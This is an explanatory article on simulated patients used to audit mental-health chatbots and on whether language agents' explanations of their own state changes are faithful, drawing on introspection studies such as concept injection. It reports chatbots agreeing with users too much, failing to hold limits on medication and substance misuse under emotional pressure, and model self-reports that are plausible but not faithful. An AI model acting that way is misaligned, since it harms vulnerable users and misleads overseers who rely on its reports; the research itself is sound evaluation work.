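# Language agents' explanations of their own changes of state, and how far they can be trusted

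## Simulated patients and why they are asked to explain themselves

In tests of artificial intelligence for mental health, a simulated patient is a language model instructed to play a person seeking help. It talks with a therapy chatbot in place of a human patient, and the testers search the record for signs of benefit or harm. In some of these tests, the model also keeps scores for the patient's state of mind and explains each change in a sentence. Suppose the patient is a heavy drinker whose description includes the belief that nothing can help them, and the chatbot urges complete abstinence. Playing the patient, the model treats this advice as an impossible demand, raises the patient's hopelessness from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale, and writes that the therapist made it more hopeless by ignoring its struggle.

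That explanation is a causal attribution, the agent's own statement of what caused a change in its state. A clinician who later reads the log finds the advice, the two numbers and the attribution. Because the same model produced both the new number and the reason for it, the attribution may not show that the advice caused the rise, even though it appears to.

### The parts of the simulation

A language model is a large neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. To write a reply, the software picks one according to those likelihoods, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The input text is called the prompt. It can contain instructions, a description of a character, the conversation so far, or all of these. Because this choice of words usually involves chance, the same prompt can lead to different replies.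 Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* that nobody can guarantee in advance how a chatbot will behave in a new situation, so it has to be tested.

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to carry out a task and passes information from one step to the next. For the drinker, that information includes the scores. Each score represents a construct, a psychological quantity such as hopelessness or confidence in staying sober. The state update is the step that changes the scores. After it, the program stores the resulting score of 5 and adds it to the prompt for the next turn, where it can affect what the patient writes from then on.

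The persona is the written description of the patient. Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 personas by combining each of five psychological vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder, with each of six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) based its personas on scenarios that clinicians had written about adolescents, and instructed the model to text like a teenager, in short, casual messages with age-appropriate shorthand. In both cases the persona is only text, so the same model can play a despairing drinker in one run and a cheerful one in the next without any change to the network.

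Most such tests need another model to do the scoring. Weilnhammer and colleagues used one model as the user and another as a judge, which scored the tested chatbot's replies. A judge of this kind is outside the conversation, whereas the drinker's attribution comes in the first person from the model that plays the patient, which is much of its appeal.

### How many people already confide in chatbots

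These tests are somewhat urgent because people already take their troubles to chatbots, most of which were not designed for the purpose. Estimates of how many people do so depend heavily on the question. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% of US adults had used AI tools in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The survey firm SSRS (2026) put the question to 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March. That same February, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reported that 10% of adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew's figure is lower even though its question was not limited to the past year, but someone who looks up the symptoms of depression could well answer yes to KFF and no to Pew.

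A May 2026 poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, reported in Newsday, put the figure at 27%, but it counted any personal, emotional or social query, including searches for entertainment. The same article cites OpenAI's own data, in which "self-expression", which includes casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection, more than doubled in under two years to 9% of all ChatGPT messages.

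Use is heavier among the young and the distressed. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in any given week, which Platformer calculated to be 1.2 million people. The figure counts people who bring such thoughts to the chatbot and does not measure the chatbot's effect on them.

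Waiting for harm to come to light would be a poor way to find that out. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They estimate that 19.2% of Americans of that age, about 8.2 million, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these, 63.3% had told nobody, so a parent or doctor would not know to ask. 91.7% rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful, but this is reassuring only if people can tell good advice from advice that agrees with them. In the Elon poll, more than a third of people who regularly used AI for personal and emotional chats thought chatbots agreed with them too much.

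### Why the patient is a simulation

The cheapest way to test a mental health chatbot's safety is to send it one worrying message and grade the reply. *TherapyProbe* (2026) describes the usual order of safety testing as bench tests with scripted scenarios, then small pilots with human participants, then clinical trials that measure symptoms. The bench tests, which come before any person is at risk, typically assess single replies.

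Single replies are a bad guide to some kinds of harm. Reassuring an anxious person once is kind, but doing it every time they ask may teach them to avoid whatever frightens them and return to the chatbot instead, and no single message would look wrong to a grader. Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 810 simulated conversations, each up to ten exchanges long, with nine chatbots. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Scores for concerning behaviour were significantly lower when a psychologically healthy simulated user made the same requests. The risk therefore depended on both the user and the length of the conversation, and a list of fixed questions captures neither. However, the simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so the results show how chatbots behave under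 pressure and cannot be used to estimate how often real users come to harm.

In *SAFE-Teen*, from November 2026, Mock and colleagues ran a conversation with a simulated teenager until the chatbot refused a request or set a limit, then copied it and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager pushed back with emotional pressure. No study of human patients could do this, because a real adolescent would remember the first conversation. Across 18 chatbots and 32,555 conversations, pushing back raised the rate of failures to maintain limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points when the chatbot had no special instructions about teenagers.

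The most important reason to simulate patients is ethical. To learn from real patients whether a chatbot deepens despair in suicidal drinkers, a researcher would have to expose them to that risk. Releasing the chatbot and watching what happens exposes people to the same risk without their consent. In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, an interview with the psychiatrist Frances (2026), the software researcher Monperrus and the engineer Stenqvist call it unconscionable to treat the public "like experimental guinea pigs", and propose simulating the patients whom clinicians worry about most. They have an interest in this conclusion because they are building a company to sell such tests, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. *DIAL* (2025), which presents a method for training simulators on real conversations with a mental health chatbot, similarly argues that simulation lets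 developers test versions quickly without exposing users to the bad ones. It still recommends that simulators complement human feedback rather than replace it entirely.

However, *VERA-MH* (2026), another simulated test of chatbot safety, acknowledges that simulated conversations are only as good as the language model's portrayal of real users. It adds that clinicians' ratings of realism do not settle whether the portrayal is accurate, because it is unclear what they should compare the conversations with. The transcripts clinicians know best come from talk therapy, and people write to chatbots much more directly than they speak to therapists.

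### What a score leaves out

A simulation's overall results can be accurate and still mislead. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A buyer who saw only the overall rate would have missed these failures, which matter most.

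Breaking a score down by topic solves that problem, but the score may still not show what the chatbot did wrong. The two studies with the largest numbers here, those of Mock and colleagues and of Weilnhammer and colleagues, scored the chatbot's behaviour, so a bad score points to something the chatbot wrote. Other simulations score the patient. *TherapyProbe* gives the example of EmoAgent, an earlier system that tracked its simulated users with a standard depression questionnaire and found worsening symptoms in 34% of simulations. That result is alarming, but it isn't enough to repair a chatbot, because it does not show which messages did the damage or whether the simulated users would have got worse anyway.

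The cause of the drinker's 5 is just as unclear. The demand for abstinence may have raised it, or abstinence may have been sound advice that the chatbot gave too early or too coldly. The rise may have been building for several turns before the advice came, or the persona's conviction that nothing can help may have pushed the number up whatever the chatbot wrote. It could also be chance, since the software picks its words partly at random. An engineer would respond differently in each case, for example by rewriting the chatbot's instructions or by changing nothing and running the session again. A clinician would also need to know whether the patient is facing something painful or giving up, because a passing rise in distress can be part of good therapy and a jump from 4 to 5 looks the same on a chart either way. A regulator deciding whether to keep a product off the market needs to know whether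 the harm came from the product or from the simulation.

Monperrus and Stenqvist say in their interview with Frances that when a chatbot fails a test, the testers should be able to explain why in terms that clinicians understand, such as a breach of boundaries or a failure to steer the person towards human support. Their own answer is a set of scoring rules, written by clinicians, for diagnosing the chatbot's conduct from the outside. The causal attribution is meant to tie a particular change in the patient to a particular message, at the moment of the change, in everyday language and from the patient's point of view. That point of view is valuable if the attribution works, because two people can take the same advice in opposite ways. A rule about abstinence advice could not show that a particular patient heard it as proof that no one was listening. The model also has to write only one more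 sentence per turn, and a reader can follow thousands of turns without interviewing anybody.

All of this assumes that the explanation is correct. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the change, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose a father snaps at his noisy children over dinner and blames the noise, and everyone at the table believes him. His explanation is plausible but probably not faithful, because he had skipped lunch, and on days when he skips lunch he snaps at them even when they are quiet.

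The drinker's explanation is plausible because the hopelessness rose straight after the advice, and most readers would have connected the two without help. A language model trained on human writing has seen many people explain why they feel worse, so it can be expected to produce such a sentence whether or not the advice affected the score. Even a correct explanation would not be enough for a clinician, because it would explain why a program changed a score, and the drinkers whom the clinician treats are not running that program. The explanation could also be wrong about the model and still accurately describe the way many real drinkers react to being told to stop. We therefore need to check separately whether it identifies what changed the agent and whether it applies to people.

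## How an agent produces an explanation of its own change

The drinker in the previous section comes from an audit of AI psychotherapists, *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026). They ran 369 sessions in which simulated patients with alcohol use disorder, based on 15 personas, met one of six "therapists". Two were ChatGPT and Gemini, instructed to use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The others were ChatGPT without those instructions, a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a chatbot instructed to do harm, and an educational booklet that the patients read in instalments.

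Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays every patient. The researchers chose it because it reasons well and they could adjust its safety filters to let it discuss suicide and drinking. A separate program runs the sessions. It gives the model the persona, the conversation so far, transcripts of earlier sessions and the patient's current scores, and logs the new scores after each reply. The model goes through five steps between the therapist's message and the patient's answer.

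### From the therapist's message to the patient's reply

The agent begins the turn with an appraisal, interpreting the therapist's message in light of the patient's beliefs, desires, intentions and conversation history. The idea comes from a psychological theory that emotions arise from what an event means to a person. At this step, the agent interprets the advice to abstain as an impossible demand because the drinker believes that nothing can help.

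The model then updates the patient's state by scoring ten constructs from 1 (very low intensity) to 5 (very high). Five concern the patient's thinking: hopelessness, negative core beliefs such as "I am worthless", preoccupation with alcohol, confidence in staying sober, and the capacity to bear distress. Three concern motivation: craving, the drive to engage in therapy, and ambivalence about change. The last two are the patient's feelings of being a burden to others and of being cut off from them. A high score is a bad sign for some constructs, such as hopelessness, and a good sign for others, such as confidence. Each persona starts with its own values, which the researchers based on studies of people with alcohol problems. The drinker's hopelessness is now at 5, so the score could not rise any further if the therapist's next message made it worse.

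The model then writes the causal attribution, in a step that Steenstra and colleagues call belief formation. The short version of the drinker's attribution is "Therapist ignored my struggle." A longer version adds that this increased the drinker's hopelessness and made them doubt that they could succeed. The name fits because the attribution is also a new belief about the therapist, which the drinker can act on.

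In the emotion regulation step, the model picks a goal, a strategy and a tactic for how the patient will deal with the feeling. The drinker's goal is to stay in control, and they pursue it by intellectualising, which distances them somewhat from the feeling. The model could instead have had the patient change the subject, set a boundary, brood, hide the feeling, vent it or do nothing about it.

Finally, the model writes the reply, which begins "Easier said than done" and is the only part the therapist sees. If the model had chosen venting, the therapist might have received a much angrier reply from a patient with the same scores.

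In the worked example, the appraisal and the attribution give different reasons for the drinker's hopelessness. According to the appraisal, the advice confirmed it by demanding the impossible, while the attribution is that it rose because the therapist ignored the drinker's struggle. Both could be true, but they call for different changes. If the demand was the cause, the chatbot should suggest a smaller first step, whereas if the neglect was, it could keep the advice and acknowledge the struggle first. The longer attribution also includes doubt about succeeding, which sounds like a fall in confidence, although the example shows a change only in hopelessness.

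Steenstra and colleagues include the attribution for two reasons. They want it to keep the patient psychologically coherent from turn to turn, by connecting what the patient perceived, how the patient changed and what the patient made of it. They also want it to give clinicians, engineers and policymakers a traceable explanation of how the therapy helped or harmed. These purposes can conflict. A real drinker might sincerely blame the therapist for despair that had other causes, so a simulated drinker who did the same could be coherent while giving an engineer the wrong cause.

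### What the order of writing shows

Because each word depends only on the text before it, the order of the five steps limits what could have caused what. Let x be the prompt, a the appraisal, s the scores, b the attribution, g the choice of emotion regulation and r the reply. If the model writes the steps in the order that Steenstra and colleagues describe, the probability of a whole turn is a product of five factors:

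P(a, s, b, g, r | x) = P(a | x) × P(s | x, a) × P(b | x, a, s) × P(g | x, a, s, b) × P(r | x, a, s, b, g)

The factor P(s | x, a) is the probability of the scores given the prompt and the appraisal. It does not include the attribution b, because the model writes b after the scores. So the sentence about the ignored struggle cannot have produced the 5. The appraisal could have, so it is a better place than the attribution to look for text that affected the score. But the persona and the therapist's message might have been enough to produce a 5 without the appraisal.

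The attribution, on the other hand, depends on the score, including any part chance played in it. Suppose that after the appraisal the model gives a hopelessness score of 5 a probability of 60% and a score of 4 a probability of 40%. The software draws a 5, and the model writes an explanation of how the therapist made the drinker more hopeless. On another run with the same message and appraisal, the software draws a 4, and the model writes an explanation of why the drinker feels no worse. Each explanation fits its score but leaves out the draw, the only difference between the two runs. Steenstra and colleagues allow for chance by running most personas more than once with each therapist, which makes the averages steadier but doesn't help someone reading a single attribution.

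The attribution could still be true. The sentence about the ignored struggle was written after the 5, so it did not cause the 5, but it may correctly report what did, just as a driver's statement to the police can accurately describe a crash it did not cause. Whatever happened inside the network to produce the 5 may also have led to the sentence a moment later.

However, Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so before answering it writes some working that users don't normally see in full. It could draft the whole turn there, including the ignored struggle and the 5, before it starts the official appraisal. An explanation with the same content as the attribution would then have come before the recorded score and could have influenced it. Steenstra and colleagues do not report what the working contained. The argument from order therefore applies to the sentence in the log, not to any earlier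 draft of it.

Steenstra and colleagues also do not say whether the model writes all five steps in a single call or whether the program calls it again for each step. They describe the method as chain-of-thought prompting, which means instructing a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. This usually happens in a single call. The appraisal would then already be in the model's context when it wrote the attribution, and the model could simply rephrase it. With separate calls, the model would have only what the program passed on. If that were just the conversation and the scores, the model would have to work out the reason for the change from the same material as any outside reader. The prompts and code are on GitHub, where anyone who plans to rely on the explanations can check this first.

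The attribution comes too late to affect its own score, but it can affect everything that follows. Once the model has written that the therapist ignored the drinker, it is probably more likely to continue with a dry "Easier said than done" than with a question about how to begin. The therapist responds to that reply, the model interprets the response in its next appraisal, and the effects can last for the rest of the session, which allows the patient up to 48 turns. A mistaken explanation of one change can therefore help to cause the next. If the model writes that the patient felt ignored at turn ten and the patient withdraws at turn eleven, the explanation may have caused the withdrawal, even though it would look to an engineer like further damage from the chatbot.

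The strength of this effect depends partly on what the program carries forward. It puts the scores into the next prompt, but Steenstra and colleagues do not say whether it also includes the text of the attribution. If it does, the model receives its own explanation as input on every later turn and may keep its output consistent with it. If it doesn't, the explanation can affect later turns only through the reply it helped shape.

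### Who gets the blame between sessions

The audit also contains another kind of attribution, which explains events in the patient's life. After each session, a language model receives the persona, the patient's final scores, the transcripts and a record of earlier events, then plays the patient through the following week. It writes a journal entry and updates the ten scores to reflect the week. It also decides whether any of ten adverse outcomes occurred, such as a relapse, dropping out of treatment, worsening shame, a suicide attempt or death by suicide.

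For each event, the model describes what happened and states how far the patient believes it was influenced by each of four things: the therapist's actions, treatment in general, the patient's own actions, and external circumstances. In one journal, quoted by a reviewer of the simulations, the patient wrote that the therapist "told me to go enjoy my bottle" and reported doing so all week. It is easy to attribute such a relapse to both the therapist and the patient, and another reviewer described a patient who blamed both. Steenstra and colleagues chose the four-way division because real patients also explain their lives by a mixture of causes, and to avoid the simplistic claim that therapy was entirely responsible. They do not specify whether the shares are percentages that add up to 100, separate ratings or only descriptions in words.

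These attributions are harder to check than the ones from the sessions. During a session, the therapist's message comes from another system, and anyone can read it in the transcript. Between sessions, a single model invents the week, the misfortune and the explanation. If it attributes a drinker's relapse to external circumstances, such as a quarrel with a brother, it has made up those circumstances as well as the relapse. The therapist may still have contributed, because the transcript and the final scores were in the prompt and could have led the model to write a worse week. But the model's instructions are to select plausible adverse events, and a relapse is plausible for a heavy drinker after almost any session.

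The design includes an attribution for each of the ten events, one of which is suicide. Taken literally, this calls for the patient's opinion on the cause of their own death. Nobody could hold such an opinion, so the explanation is a narrator's judgment written in the patient's voice.

These verdicts may also affect the audit's main safety figures. Steenstra and colleagues define total adverse outcomes as the number of negative life events "attributed to therapy", but don't say how large a share the therapist or the treatment must have for an event to count. Perhaps they counted every event, in which case the verdicts don't change the total. But if the shares decided which events counted, a chatbot would look safer with patients who tend to blame themselves.

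### Explanations by other authors and in other orders

*PatientHub* (2026) points out that existing methods of simulating patients use incompatible data formats, prompts and measures, which can make other simulators difficult to compare with this one. But three designs are similar enough to show what changes when the explanation comes at a different point or from a different model. In all three, a language model chooses the scores, whereas some simulators compute the patient's state outside the model.

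The audit's patient was developed from SimPatient, a system for training human counsellors that Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) present in *Scaffolding Empathy*. The trainee types a message, and one instance of GPT-4o writes the patient's reply. Another instance then reads the message and the reply and scores four factors from 1 to 10: control over drinking, confidence, self-awareness, and how strongly alcohol triggers cravings. It gives its reasons in the third person. The reply is written before the new scores and reasons, so they cannot have influenced it.

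The researchers included reasons because counsellors and students had asked for them in interviews. In a sample session, the patient admits to drinking more than intended, and the scoring model lowers control from 5 to 4, with the admission as the reason. On the next turn the patient talks about silence and loneliness, and the model lowers control to 3, again with the admission as the reason. The counsellor had asked only ordinary, sympathetic questions. The conversation was probably bringing out a problem that had been there all along, since the patient is unlikely to have been losing control over alcohol from one message to the next. The model's reasons are evidence for a low score, but the trainee could easily mistake them for an account of what made the patient worse.

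At least one user seems to have read the scores that way. A professional counsellor who tried SimPatient said that seeing them move confirmed that "whatever I sent there, that was good". A trainee who read the falling control score in the sample session the same way would learn to stop asking about the patient's drinking, the intended subject of the conversation.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, use a simulated user to test how well chatbots give emotional support, and suggest training chatbots on its feedback. After each message from the chatbot, one step produces an updated emotion score together with the user's "inner thoughts" about the change. Another step uses both to write the reply. In a simplified version of their notation, the scoring step is

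(eₜ, hₜ) = f(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

where S is the simulated user, c the conversation, e the emotion score, h the thoughts, and t the number of the turn. The equation returns the score and the thoughts as a pair, so it does not show which the model writes first. Either can affect the reply, but the equation alone cannot tell us whether the thoughts could have affected the score.

To validate the method, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the thoughts with a questionnaire about helping relationships. The ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.82. This is limited evidence, because the same model had written the thoughts and the scores in the same step, so they would probably agree even if neither reflected how a person would feel. The researchers also showed 100 dialogue contexts to four human annotators, who judged the emotional changes and the thoughts reasonable 89.5% of the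 time. This shows that the explanations are plausible, but not whether they are faithful. The rules that a model writes in advance for how the user will react to different kinds of reply are more useful for checking the explanations. If the thoughts give a reason that contradicts these rules, either the model did not follow the rules or the explanation is wrong.

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the simulated user into three parts. A "Thinker" writes how the user interprets the chatbot's message, what the user feels and what the user now wants. The program stores this in a memory hidden from the chatbot, and a "Talker" uses it to write the user's reply. After the conversation, an "Evaluator" reads the whole record and scores the chatbot on ten qualities, such as empathy and whether it helped to solve the problem. GPT-4o serves as both Thinker and Talker, and a different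 model, Qwen3-235B, is the Evaluator. GPT-4o therefore writes the interpretations before the chatbot is scored, and has no score of its own to justify.

| Design | What the models write | Order | Who explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steenstra and colleagues, 2026 audit | Ten patient scores, an appraisal and a first-person attribution | Appraisal, scores, attribution, reply | The model that plays the patient and sets the scores |
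| Steenstra and colleagues, SimPatient | Four patient scores and third-person reasons | Reply, then scores with reasons | A separate instance, which also sets the scores |
| Zhang and colleagues, Sentient Agent | One emotion score and inner thoughts | Score and thoughts in one step, then reply | The model that plays the user and sets the score |
| Ye and colleagues, EmoHarbor | Interpretations, feelings and goals in words, and ten scores for the chatbot | Interpretation and reply on each turn, scores at the end | The model that plays the user, while another sets the scores |

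Ye and colleagues also provide evidence that text written before a score can change it. They collected 183 conversations between people and five chatbots, and the people rated each conversation. Several language models rated the same conversations under three conditions: with the conversation alone, with the person's profile added, and with both the profile and the Thinker's guess at the person's state of mind on each turn. For Qwen3-235B, the correlation with people's own ratings of how well the chatbot had helped to solve their problem rose from 0.35 to 0.49 with the profile, and to 0.57 with the guesses as well. Only the added text differed between conditions, so it must have changed the scores. It didn't always bring them closer to people's ratings. For another model, Kimi-K2, the correlation for safety fell from 0.54 with the conversation alone to 0.46 with both additions.

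This makes it more likely that the appraisals in the audit influence the scores that follow them. The evidence is indirect, because in EmoHarbor one model reads what another has written, and the scores rate the chatbot, not the patient. Steenstra and colleagues do not report a direct test, such as deleting the drinker's appraisal, or replacing it with a more hopeful one, and checking whether the hopelessness score still reaches 5.

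## What the agent's internal state is, and whether the model can observe it

"Therapist ignored my struggle" explains a change in the simulated drinker's state. That state could be the score in the log, the numbers inside the network that produced the score, or the despair of the real drinkers whom the simulation represents, and the explanation can be true of one of these and false of another.

### Three kinds of state

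The recorded state consists of the scores and notes in the simulation's log or prompt. For the drinker, it is a hopelessness score that went from 4 to 5, and anyone with the log can check it.

Network activations are the numbers that the language model computes to produce its next word. A large model has dozens of layers, and for each piece of text, every layer takes a list of thousands of numbers and adds its results to it. This computation produced the 5, but the log contains none of it. Google has not released the network behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Steenstra and colleagues could not have inspected its activations while it played the patient.

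The modelled human state is a real patient's state of mind, which the simulation represents. This is the state clinicians care about, and it exists only in people.

Suppose the therapist's message demanded abstinence and ignored what the drinker had just said, and the score rose from 4 to 5. Suppose also that a message acknowledging the struggle would have left the score at 4. The attribution is then true of the recorded state, because ignoring the drinker raised the score. It could still be false of the activations, if a reader takes it to mean that something like despair grew stronger in the network. The network may have produced a 5 only because high scores are likely in records of sessions that are going badly. The attribution could also be false of people, if most heavy drinkers have heard so much cold advice that one more message hardly affects them.

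Conversely, if this 5 came from the persona's belief that nothing can help, the attribution would be wrong about the recorded state, even if many real drinkers lose hope when a counsellor ignores their struggle.

An experimenter can make the recorded state differ from what the network computed. For example, if the model has left the drinker's hopelessness at 3, the experimenter can pause the program, change the 3 to a 5, and ask the agent why hopelessness rose. The true answer is that somebody edited the number, but the prompt contains no record of the edit. The agent may well blame the therapist, and that explanation would be false however well it fit the conversation. The model may still be able to detect the edit, because just before the digit the network had computed that a 3 was likely, and later computation can draw on those earlier activations if the program continues the same text.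 An experiment at Anthropic, described below, comes close to testing whether models use them.

Two runs can also record the same score with different activations. The scale has only five values, so many different computations end in a 5. The 5 might follow strong activity in a pattern associated with despair in one run, and in a pattern closer to anger at the therapist, which is not among the audit's ten constructs, in the other. An engineer comparing the logs would find no difference, and if both logs contained the same attribution, it might be correct for only one of the runs.

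Finally, the model might play a despairing patient without any matching state of its own, as an actor can play a murderer. It is then unclear whether the attribution is supposed to explain the model's state or the patient's.

### The character's explanation and the model's

The network has never tried to stop drinking, so "my struggle" can only refer to the drinker's struggle in the story. On one view, the whole attribution is therefore a line of fiction. A novelist who writes that a heroine weeps because her brother forgot her birthday is not confessing to anything, and may have written the scene for a quite different reason, such as needing an ending for the chapter.

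Both explanations of the weeping can be true, and the same goes for the drinker. Within the story, the therapist may well have ignored the drinker. The model's explanation would instead name the parts of the prompt and the computations that led to the 5. The log gives the character's explanation, but an engineer needs the model's. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that a model can give that explanation. They argue that a model generates explanations by the same process as its other output, with no access to information about that process.

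The opposing view is that the role has real internal structure. To write the heroine consistently, the novelist has to keep track of what she feels, and a network may have to do something similar. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found evidence of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critical response, they found 171 emotion concepts in the activations, including frustration and desperation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, adds that the model represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, and that artificially strengthening these representations changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. If Gemini works similarly, it may have a pattern for the drinker's despair that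 helps produce the score, and the attribution could be right or wrong about that pattern.

That pattern would not show that the model despairs, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude does. The representations for the present speaker overlap with ones drawn from third-person stories. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) likewise note in *Don't Ask* that emotion probes, simple classifiers that read an emotion from the activations, detect the feelings of any character in a text. The network might represent the drinker's despair in much the same way when summarising a novel about them.

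Reading an emotion from activations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a story's word choice evidently reveals a lot about its emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried the same thing with static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Averaging the vectors over a story picked the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing, even though the instructions for the stories forbade naming the emotion. This replication used new stories, not Claude's, and it does not weaken the results of the strengthening experiments, which are better evidence that the representations have an effect.

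*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* raises a different objection, that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, motivation and decision speed, whereas Claude's representations adjust its output without doing this. A pattern that makes gloomy words more likely may therefore be a poor model of the state of a person who has stopped listening.

The two views can be reconciled, since real structure in the network can produce a line of fiction. But the attribution is useful to an engineer only if the model can report on that structure.

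### Planting a known thought

Asking a model about its internal states cannot show whether it observes them, because it can write a convincing report either way. The experimenter needs a state whose content is already known. Lindsey (2026) plants such a state in the model in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey records the activations a just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words, ā. He then adds the result, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h at one layer while the model answers an unrelated question:

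v = a − ā

h′ = h + αv

In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into it and that some trials contain one. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning that concept. Without the last condition, a model that started writing about bread for no reason could succeed by inferring from its own words that a thought about bread had been injected.

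There is a real risk that a model will infer its state from its own text instead of observing it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that a model could tell its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It was apparently judging the sentence, as any reader could. The drinker's model could likewise infer despair from the gloomy lines it has just written.

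Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Third, the state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must represent the state as its own, and not just output the word that the injection makes likely. Lindsey concedes that his evidence for the fourth condition is indirect.

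Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, Anthropic's production models never reported an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

The 80% of trials that failed are more relevant to anyone reading a log. The model often failed to report weak injections, and strong ones could dominate its answer. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The explanation in the prompt also helped a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Even in successful trials, he could verify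 only that the model had detected an injection and named the concept. The model may have invented its remarks about how the thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the case of the overwritten score. He gives the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind, but replaces its answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asks whether the model meant to say that. Normally the model calls it an accident. If he injects the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model more often says it intended the word. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting the one for "bread" only after the answer, does not have this effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depends partly on what the network had computed before the word appeared.

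This suggests that a model might disown an edited 5 if asked whether it had meant to write it. In a simulation, however, the model is asked why hopelessness rose, which presupposes that it did. And when the injection led Claude to accept "bread" as intended, Claude also made up a reason for thinking of the word.

### Replications and doubts

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither reported one in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models named the right concept far less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple".

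The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected and tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then give a default answer. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up the content afterwards. An attribution produced this way would be right that the drinker's state had changed but would give a stock reason for the change. "The therapist ignored me" could be such a reason, since it is a very ordinary one for a patient to feel worse.

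Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, 29% of its replies said it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect at those layers.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question how to interpret the effect. In Lindsey's design, "somebody changed my activations" and "something odd is going on" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh et al. added trials in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still failed to reliably distinguish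 text manipulation from injection. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain both results.

This criticism applies especially to simulated patients, because a persona is also an instruction to be preoccupied with something. A model that cannot tell the effect of "you are obsessed with bread" from a change inside its network may have as much trouble telling the effect of "nothing can help you" from the effect of the therapist's last message.

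Other work makes it harder to dismiss the reports as an accident of wording. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the process in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to it, and together they suppress later features that otherwise produce a default "no". The version of the model that was not trained as an assistant could not tell whether an injection had occurred, and reported one about 40% of the time either way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text the same and varies the position of the injection. It identifies internal components that affect both whether the model reports an injection and which position it names.

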